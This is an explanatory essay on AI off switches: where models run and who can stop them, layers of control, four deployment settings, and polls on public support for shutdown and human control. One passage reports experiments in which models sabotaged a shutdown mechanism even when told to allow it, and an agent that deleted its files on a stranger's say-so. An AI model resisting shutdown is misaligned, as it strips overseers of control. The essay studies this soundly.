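# Public Beliefs About Switching Off AI and the Controls That Exist in Deployment

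## Where an AI system runs and who can stop it

An off switch, or kill switch, for artificial intelligence is any means of stopping an AI system at will. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of the likely American voters surveyed agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Legislators in several countries have begun to write off switches into bills and statutes. However, the power to stop a system is spread across chip makers, data centres, AI developers, resellers and the customers who use it. Each can usually stop some of what is running, but often none of them can stop all of it.

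Whether anyone could unplug a dangerous AI depends on where it runs. A data centre's owner can cut its power, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that runs only in data centres. They are unsure that anyone could shut it down once copies have spread to personal computers.

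### What there is to unplug

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until a computer loads them and calculates with them to produce an answer, a step called inference. Cutting the power stops inference but does not delete the weights, just as closing a word processor does not delete a saved letter.

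Most people who use AI don't have a copy of the model's weights. The developer keeps the weights on servers, and the customer's software sends questions and receives answers over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Whoever runs the API can cut off one user, a group of users or everyone, which is called access revocation.

A chatbot returns text, and its reader decides what to do with it. An agent takes actions, often over many steps, through tools such as a web browser, a file system or a bank login. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, draws a distinction that matters for stopping an agent, between the model and the program that carries out its requests. When a model is told to send an email, it only outputs a request. An ordinary program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends the email. Anything the model outputs about its own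 shutdown likewise has no effect until the program executes it. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. Developers often run such programs inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach.

Several firms are involved in getting an AI model to its users. A chip maker sells processors to the operator of a data centre. A developer trains a model and runs it in a data centre that it owns or rents. A cloud company may resell the model alongside its other services, and a business builds it into a product for its own users. Rozenshtein writes that the weights of a model served over an API never leave the developer's servers. That is right for ordinary users, who receive only outputs, but not quite right for resold models. AWS states in *Does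 Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it deploys the models it resells inside its own network, in accounts that the model makers cannot access. The developer of such a model therefore needs the reseller's cooperation, or a prior arrangement with it, to stop those copies.

A popular AI service runs many copies of the same model. It loads the weights onto many machines because one could not answer every user, and resellers run their own copies elsewhere. There can be several copies even before a model goes on sale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and how Nvidia tried a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Each site updates its own copy of the weights, so unplugging one of the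 two data centres would stop half the machines but leave a full copy of the model at the other.

### Three layers of control

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, sorts the available controls into three layers and adds that it did not specify a mechanism in its survey question.

The first, or "upstream", layer of control is computing hardware. Governments can license the sale of the specialised chips that large models need, and engineers have proposed chips that can prove their identity or location remotely. Controls at this layer work best before a dangerous system exists. Export controls, as Perez points out, govern who acquires a chip and not what the chip does afterwards. Some researchers want processors that run only while a regulator or manufacturer keeps renewing a licence, so that they stop by default. In mid-2025 Barnett and colleagues gave chip-level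 controls of this kind their lowest grade for readiness, the grade for technology without a working prototype, and gave the tracking of chip shipments their highest.

The midstream layer acts on the deployed model. A provider can revoke access, remove a capability, or apply a correction milder than a shutdown. These controls are quick and can be precise, but they work only when users reach the model through a provider instead of running the weights themselves.

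The downstream layer consists of power, network and physical access to data centres, and it is what people have in mind when they talk about unplugging AI. Cutting the electricity also stops whatever else is running on the same supply, and Perez warns that it may destroy logs that investigators would need. The electricity also does not always come from a utility that a government could call. Developers plan to build off-grid data centres with their own generation, although in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) the energy investor Jigar Shah predicts that much of this capacity will never appear. A forum essay, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, concedes that off-grid power and scattered computing would weaken any control through electricity. It still argues for electricity controls because they would probably not fail at the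 same moments, or for the same reasons, as controls on chips or cloud services. That seems a fair reason to have this layer, but not to rely on it.

All three layers describe a model in a data centre. They fit an agent less well, because part of an agent is a program that may be running in a customer's office. Perez's own list of places where someone can halt a running agent is finer:

| Where a halt can act | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves |
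|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The agent's connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program may retry, or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud operator | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program goes on, with requests to tools already sent |
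| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold keep working |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the building |

The agent's tool connections and the server running its program have no obvious place in the Institute's scheme, yet they are the points closest to where damage happens. Stopping the system at any point on the list does not recall an email already sent or reverse a payment already made.

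### One model in four settings

Suppose a small import firm uses a language model to check its suppliers' invoices, and the bookkeeper notices that the model has been approving forgeries.

**A hosted chatbot.** The bookkeeper has been pasting invoices into a web page and paying the ones the model approves. She can stop at once by closing the page, and the firm can cancel its subscription. The provider can block the firm's account in moments or withdraw the model from all its customers, which takes longer. In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and the company withdrew both from everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's return and fallout* records that one of the two was back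 for users worldwide on July 1, with customers of the big cloud resellers following soon after. A withdrawal stops inference but leaves the weights intact. If the provider blocks only the import firm, the model keeps answering everyone else, including when they paste in forged invoices.

**An agent on the firm's machine can call a hosted model.** In this case, the firm has installed a program on an office computer and given it the bank login. The program sends each invoice to the provider's model and pays whatever the model approves. If the provider revokes access, its model's approvals stop, but the program keeps running. It may still have approved payments to make, or it may be set to use a rival's model when the usual one fails. The provider cannot turn the program off, but the firm can do so in seconds. The firm can also ask the bank to cancel the login, which is safer because the program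 stays locked out of the account even if someone restarts it. The firm cannot stop the model for anyone else.

How quickly an agent is stopped in this setting depends mostly on when somebody notices a problem. An agent that pays bills overnight can keep running until morning before anyone checks it. The person who notices may also lack permission to stop it. Perez imagines an agent controlling a connected oven that overheats while the only person at home is a child with no account.

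**Downloaded weights.** Suppose instead that the firm uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, on a computer in its back room. The bookkeeper can stop that copy by unplugging the computer. Almost nobody else can stop it, except someone with the legal power to enter the building. The developer has no account to close, and every other downloaded copy keeps running. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such models after release, and that users can get past the built-in safeguards by further training or by a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats them.

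**Stolen weights.** Finally, suppose a thief copies the hosted model's weights from the provider's servers and uses them to forge invoices. Shutting down the provider's whole service would not affect the thief's copy. Someone would have to find the machine running it and get the thief, the police, or the operator of a data centre where the thief has rented processors to switch it off. That could take days or never happen. Barnett and colleagues say that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once malicious actors have them. One remedy they list is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. They give this remedy the lowest grade for readiness, the same as the chip-level controls.

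Another forum essay, *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, compares AI with computer worms, from the Morris Worm of 1988 to Conficker and WannaCry, which kept spreading no matter how many machines people unplugged. The comparison works well for how AI could copy itself, but less well for where it could run. A worm is small and can run on whatever computer it infects, while the largest models need racks of expensive processors in buildings that somebody owns and can inspect. That protection is lost when a smaller model fits on a home computer. For that case, Barnett and colleagues offer little beyond topics for research: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons, or pervasive cyber weapons.

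### Stopping, confining and directing

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a thing is, how it behaves and what would stop it. Perez describes the escalator button as the simplest stop, because the danger is in plain view, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. Someone who applies this picture of an escalator to AI will expect one machine and one button. That expectation fits the import firm's back-room computer but is misleading for the other three settings.

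"Control" can mean at least three different things: stopping a system so that it no longer runs, confining it so that it runs but cannot reach beyond certain limits, or directing it so that it does what its operators want. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models combines directing and stopping when it defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

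In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. According to Perez, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited network and tool access. OpenAI confined Astra but continued to develop it, though a reader who heard that the company had brought the model under control might well have pictured a shutdown.

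Stopping an AI system is even easier to confuse with directing it, because a user can type "stop" to an agent, but this is an instruction that works only if the model complies. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez reviews, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that order into the system prompt, the standing instruction that outranks anything a user types, made most of the models more likely to resist. These situations were contrived, and models often identify such situations as possible tests. In a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour over shutdown was about 16%.

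Agents can also comply too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An off switch that relies on persuading the model can fail in both ways, whereas cancelling the import firm's bank login takes effect whatever the model produces. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on such controls, which the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

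## Polls on the off switch

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It asked whether they agreed with this statement, which appears in its *AI Toplines* (2026): "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Of the respondents, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed, and 9% were not sure.

Agreement was high in every political group: 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans. It was 89% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 84% among Donald Trump's voters, and 76% among those who chose someone else or did not vote. Agreement was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%, but the survey included only 215 of them, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

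The pollsters found their respondents through opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, usually for a small reward. They weighted the answers to match the electorate by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The margin of error of 4.2 points covers chance variation, but not the ways volunteers differ from everyone else. In response to this concern, the AI Policy Institute cites a 2023 test in which it paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. But YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, so the test could not have revealed a fault that all such panels share. The wording of the question is a bigger worry than the sample, which would have to be extraordinarily bad to turn an evenly divided public into a split of 86 to 6.

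### What the question left out

The question did not specify how AI would be switched off, who would control the switch, or what would justify using it. Voters who agreed may have pictured anything from a company withdrawing its chatbot to a president ordering a utility to cut power to a data centre. The most demanding word in the question is "guaranteed", because no developer or government can guarantee that an open-weight model can be switched off.

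In its summary, the AI Policy Institute writes that voters want the most powerful systems to be "built only if they can be shut down". This slightly overstates the results, because the off-switch question did not cover whether a company should abandon a system it could not stop. On a more closely related question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

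The off-switch question also mentioned no drawback or opposing argument. For eight of the survey's other proposals, respondents read a short argument from supporters and another from critics before giving their view, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The table compares some of these proposals with the three statements presented without arguments.

| Proposal | Opposing argument given | For | Against | Not sure |
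|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | No | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | No | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show control | No | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Safety tests before release | Yes | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | Yes | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Yes | 69% | 14% | 17% |
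| Shared safety standards with other countries | Yes | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Some of the gap probably comes from the question format, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, especially on subjects they have thought little about. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The question order may also have contributed. If voters saw the questions in the order the AI Policy Institute printed them, they had already answered six about government oversight of AI, two of which mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons. Shortly before the off switch question, they had also read that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems. The statement also said that Congress should address the risk, so voters who wanted Congress to act but doubted that the risk was serious could not answer accurately.

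The rest of the gap may come from the policies themselves. These figures don't show how much support the off switch would have had if respondents had been given a counterargument. A future survey could test this by giving half of its respondents one, such as that a switch could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on a model, and that hackers might find a way to use it.

Until someone runs that comparison, it would be a mistake to conclude from the 86% for an off switch and the 70% for cybersecurity that voters care more about the switch. That mistake could do harm, because strong cybersecurity protects a model's weights from theft, and the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. Respondents did not hear that argument. The question described cybersecurity as a way to keep foreign governments from getting American technology, and it listed compliance costs and slower development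 as critics' objections.

The drop in support between the two kinds of question is clearest among younger voters. In the detailed tables (crosstabs) that the AI Policy Institute (2026) released with its survey, 46% of voters aged 18 to 34 supported safety tests before release and 32% opposed them. Support for the tests was 28 points lower than support for an off switch in this group, compared with 15 points lower across the whole sample. In the same age group, 51% supported whistleblower protection. Among those aged 65 and over, 83% supported the tests and 78% supported whistleblower protection. Younger voters may prefer off switches to tests, but it seems at least as likely that many agreed to the off switch without feeling strongly about it.

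### How the alternative changes support for a pause

The same survey shows how much an answer can depend on the other options. When voters were asked to choose between a ban on new data centres in their community and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% chose the ban, described in the same way, when the alternative was data centres with safeguards on the AI systems inside them.

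All 1,007 people answered both versions, so at least 19% of them must have picked the ban the first time and dropped it the second. Rules for AI may not be what changed their minds, since the package of safeguards also included help for workers, such as retraining. But the result shows that many people who choose a ban will give it up for something milder.

Support swung even more on a question closer to the off switch, which asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research had shown that such systems would be safe. In the survey, 63% preferred the ban to no regulation at all, but 21% preferred it to mandatory safeguards. The AI Policy Institute interprets the first result as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. The same may be true of support for the off switch, because voters could compare it only with not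 having one, and agreeing was the only way to object to having no control at all. On its website, the AI Policy Institute concedes that the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question".

Other polls about stopping AI development have had equally varied results. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the main findings. Three more polls date from September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. Another is the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The news site Common Dreams reported on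 the third, in which Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed bill to pause advanced AI and ban "superintelligent" programs that could resist attempts to shut them down.

| Poll | Choice offered | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safeguards | 21% |
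| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is shown to be safe | 64% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Agree or disagree with the bill | More than two-thirds |
| Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |

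The polls' dates and samples differ too little to explain why support for stopping ranges from 21% to more than two-thirds. A clear majority supported stopping when people could only support or oppose it, or when the alternative was no regulation. Just under half chose it in the Politico poll, where the alternative was to continue for the sake of the benefits. Whenever people could choose something in between, fewer than a third wanted to stop. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% chose to slow down, far more than wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in a poll that month, Americans also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

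Some people appear to support almost any proposal that sounds careful. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. So at least 37% must have supported both, although the two cannot happen at the same time. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the questions did not include that sequence.

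Both sponsors that asked about shutdown want more regulation. The Future of Life Institute called its results "a clear mandate for policymakers". The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a release about an earlier survey in battleground states and districts, includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act". A sponsor decides what to ask, and one that wants an off switch has little reason to ask which trade-offs would lead voters to give it up. This is no reason to think that either sponsor misreported anything, and the AI Policy Institute published its survey's full wording, which allows others to criticise it.

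### Human control in the autumn polls

A better-designed poll also points to a general wish for control. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. The respondents came from a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited at random rather than volunteering. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points.

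*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents were not calling everything important, so a tendency to agree with any survey question cannot account for much of the result. Of these polls, this one provides the best evidence that a large majority wants humans to stay in charge of AI. It is weaker evidence of support for an off switch, because "human control" need not mean stopping a system.

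The Quinnipiac University Poll did mention a drawback when it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes, the same share that wanted an off switch in June. So support does not always fall when a question mentions a drawback. However, many people would welcome slower development. In the Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A harder test would mention a drawback that people want to avoid, such as losing a service they use at work.

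The June question about sharing safety standards with other countries comes closest to such a test. In it, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that critics feared foreign influence over American companies and slower progress while China continued without restrictions. Support was 55% overall, the lowest for any of the eight proposals presented with arguments, and 49% among Republicans. Some of those who said no may simply dislike international agreements, but the result is still a reason not to assume that support for an off switch would hold up against a similar argument about China.

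Fear of AI was widespread by September. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. Landymore reports that about two-thirds of people in the Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. These polls followed a series of public warnings from people in the industry, including an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together. But the warnings had little effect on whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55% expected more harm in March and 53% did in September.

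In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. An off switch can help with both, since a provider can cut off a criminal as well as a malfunctioning agent. But the provider first has to notice the criminal among its customers, so an off switch is of little use against human misuse without monitoring.

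#### Agreement between the parties

The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties negligible and says the widest in its study, on export controls, was 11 points, but its own topline results show larger gaps. Asked to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. The parties also differed by 14 points on whether to ban local data centres or allow them without AI-specific rules.

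Other pollsters found similar divisions in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. In the Associated Press poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although similar shares of both parties gave priority to human control. Democrats and Republicans agree that someone should be able to stop AI, but they differ more on how dangerous it is and how much development to give up, so their agreement on an off switch may not extend to the details of a bill.

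One of those details is who gets to use the switch, and none of these pollsters asked about it. The obvious candidates are not popular. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Voters in the June survey preferred safety standards led by the government to standards led by companies, by 62% to 24%, but that does not mean they trust whoever is in government. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. The AI Kill Switch Act, or any bill like it, has to give somebody the power to use the switch, and a voter who wants a switch may not want that person to have it.

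It is also unclear how many votes the issue would change. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two top issues. This may change. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. For now, a legislator who ignores the demand for an off switch probably risks little at an election. All of these polls were of Americans, and people in countries without large AI companies of their own may think differently about who should be able to stop one.

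### What people know about AI and shutdown

In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about the AI of the day before asking for their opinions about advanced AI. For each of 16 abilities, respondents said whether AI already had it, would gain it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half gave the right answer about whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer did about whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

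Researchers have recorded models doing both in controlled tests. The survey therefore treated these as things AI could already do, and it marked people wrong if they expected them in two or three years or answered "never" or "not sure". The low scores therefore do not show that most people believe AI could never resist. Some of the answers marked wrong are also defensible. Someone who thinks of a chatbot on a company's servers may know about the tests and still doubt that the chatbot could do anything to keep itself running. The answer key also counted AI's inability to feel genuine emotions as a fact, which some philosophers would dispute.

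Ignorance does not seem to drive the demand for control. Bryson Gillette divided respondents by score into high (24%), middle (61%) and low (15%) groups. In the high group, 77% thought the possibility of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% in the low group. High scorers were also more likely to want superhuman AI either banned for good or held back until it is safe and controllable (72% versus 49%). They were older and more educated than average, which may explain part of the difference.

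People who merely considered themselves knowledgeable had different views. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Support was 52% among people who worked in AI or machine learning. These workers may be more confident because they understand the technology or because they earn their living from it.

The test also suggests that people can support an off switch for opposite reasons. A voter who has never heard of AI resisting shutdown may think of the switch as a basic part that any machine should have. Another voter, who has read about the tests, may want a guarantee because she doubts that an ordinary switch would work. Both would have agreed with the sentence in the June survey. Researchers would need to ask people open-ended questions about how they see AI to tell these two views apart.

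## How people picture AI and its control

One study asked thousands of Americans an open-ended question about how AI works, though not about how to stop it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and collected answers in 12 of the 16 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." after reading that the researchers cared about how people thought, not about accuracy.

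After discarding unusable answers, including 276 that looked like they were written by ChatGPT, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. Software sorted most of these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 common pictures of AI. No picture came close to a majority. The table lists seven of the pictures, each with a guess at what stopping AI would involve if someone took it literally. Only the shares come from the study, which did not ask about stopping AI.

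| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Stopping it, if the comparison held |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or an engine | 10% | Turn it off or put it down |
| Brain | 10% | No obvious way short of destroying it |
| Search engine | 9% | Its owner takes the site offline |
| Assistant | 8% | Tell it to stop, or dismiss it |
| Robot | 8% | Cut its power |
| Child | 4% | Teach it to behave |
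| Lifeform, such as a plant | 2% | Root out every copy |

Several of these pictures fit one of the import firm's four settings but mislead about the others. The search engine fits a hosted chatbot well, since the provider can withdraw it. The lifeform better fits downloaded weights, which can keep spreading no matter what the developer does. The assistant may be the most misleading picture of an agent, because it suggests that telling the AI to stop will be enough.

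A person's metaphor for AI may not reflect their views on controlling it, though. Someone who compares AI to an engine because good input produces good output is thinking about how to use it, and may never have considered how to switch it off. Even the lifeform cluster, which Cheng and colleagues describe as potentially beyond human control, includes a mild comparison with a plant producing a flower or a fruit.

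People's metaphors for AI also became more human-like over the period. The researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it", and the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those with computers and search engines became rarer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes an earlier series of surveys in which Americans also saw more of a mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021. If the trend has continued, more people may now think of stopping AI as something like dismissing an employee. That is speculation, and the metaphors date from before agents were in wide use.

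### Databases, scripts and programmers

A survey from August 2025 asked more directly how people think chatbots work. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults and released the data, which Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed again. Nearly everyone (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer could say what happens when a chatbot answers a question:

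- 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% chose the answer that Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.
- 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought that a person in the background writes each answer.

Using chatbots did not seem to help, since only 27% of regular users chose the correct answer. Mishra judges the people who chose the database a little harshly, because some chatbots search the web before they answer, and a user who has seen one list its sources has reason to think that it looks things up. But many people also misunderstood how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% knew that the systems learn from huge amounts of text, and 33% thought that programmers had written down the rules.

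These mistakes could make AI seem easier to control than it is. Someone who believes that programmers wrote an AI system's rules might reasonably conclude that they can add another rule telling it to stop when asked. People can rewrite a script or delete a database entry, but a trained model's weights don't contain written rules that someone could edit in the same way.

Some people disagree with warnings about AI because they expect humans to control it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, surveyed 1,101 Americans, apparently in 2023, about a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the 342 people who disagreed, 8.8% wrote in their explanations that AI would be under human control. One argued that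 "humans will always have the ability to program AI". Another admitted to not understanding AI well, but could not see why the computer running a dangerous one "cannot just be shut off".

The 8.8% comes to about 30 people, or fewer than 3% of everyone surveyed. It counts only those who mentioned control unprompted, when they could have given any reason. Others may have believed that AI will stay under control without writing it down, so the figure does not measure how many people hold that belief. Far more of those who disagreed (36%) wrote that other problems mattered more. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, and may come up with one only when asked.

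People who learn how a chatbot produces text may still misunderstand how to stop it. A person can know that a model predicts the next word and still assume that it sits on one computer. For an off switch, it matters more whether people understand where the copies are and who holds them, and the 2025 questions that Mishra describes did not test that.

### An assistant that switches itself on

The metaphors and the chatbot survey show what people already think. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 2,702 American participants, that tried to change how people picture AI and measured the effects. The experiments were designed to separate autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which films and news stories often conflate.

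All participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and finds information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time, and did so when a cool breeze entered the room. It then dropped its calculations and began to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody turned it on for a new calculation. To vary sentience, the researchers described Corion as feeling either intense pleasure at the breeze or nothing. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience, while the third and fourth used all four combinations of autonomy and sentience.

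Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be. Autonomy raised these ratings in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience raised them in the second experiment, but not in the two larger ones that followed. Sentience had the greater effect on most of the other measures, especially on whether people thought Corion had a mind. Autonomy therefore raised perceived harm more than sentience did fairly consistently, but the effect was small. It was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and accounted for roughly 0.3% of the variation in ratings in the largest.

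Making AI seem more autonomous increased people's sense that it was harmful, but did not change their support for bans on advanced AI in any of the three experiments. People who saw AI as more harmful were, however, more likely to support bans. This is some evidence against the idea that frightening pictures of AI lead directly to demands for tougher laws, but not strong evidence, because a few sentences about a fictional assistant give people little reason to change their minds about a global ban. One of the three questions about bans also concerned "AI-enhanced humans", which have little to do with Corion.

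Pauketat and colleagues told participants whether Corion could turn itself on, but did not ask them whether its owner could turn it off for good. The researchers also described Corion's autonomy in seven statements at once, including that it acted independently of others, so there is no way to tell how much of the fear came from its power to switch itself on.

### What experts think about turning AI off

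*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. The study has since been published in *AI & Society*. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that the data date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

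| Average rating of the 71 developments | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The public expected less from AI in general than the experts did, but thought it more likely that "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", so they were not simply agreeing with every dramatic prediction. When judging whether a development was good or bad overall, experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how much risk is worth accepting, and teaching people how AI works would not settle that part.

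Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts partly through their own academic contacts, and expertise in building AI does not necessarily include knowing how to stop it. Experts disagree about whether AI can simply be turned off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7, but safety researchers averaged 1.3.

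Only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part. The pattern in the answers is more informative than the averages. Experts who thought that AIs could always be turned off also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view.

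Both labels describe what the AI is like but not where it runs. This seems to be a weakness in both expert and public arguments about off switches. A spreadsheet program is a tool without goals, yet its maker cannot switch off every copy, while a highly autonomous agent may be easy to stop if it depends on a single account. Field's question has the same gap. An expert might disagree with it because she expects AIs to resist or because she is thinking of stolen weights. Her answer would be the same in either case, though the first worry calls for controls that an agent cannot alter and the second for better security.

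### Control over one's own work

People who tell pollsters that they want humans to control AI may not be thinking about shutdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) argues that they want control over their own lives. According to the pollster who wrote it for the think tank, voters asked to choose lean towards being more worried about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. In focus groups, young Americans feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers.

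An off switch does little for these people. A clerk whose employer replaces her with software loses control of her working life even if the software works as intended and its developer can turn it off at any time. She might want a say in whether the firm adopts it, or help finding another job.

For businesses, control of AI can conflict with an off switch. The pollster found that 86% of business owners and executives thought full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. A firm that took this literally would want its own copy of the model weights, and then no provider could cut off its access, even in an emergency. A politician who promises people control over AI could mean either ownership or an off switch.

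We don't know how many people have each meaning in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation reasonably infers what people mean by control from what they worry about, but it does not report in its article that it asked them to define the word. A voter who worries about her job can also want the most powerful systems to have an off switch.

### "Kill switch", "escape" and "rogue"

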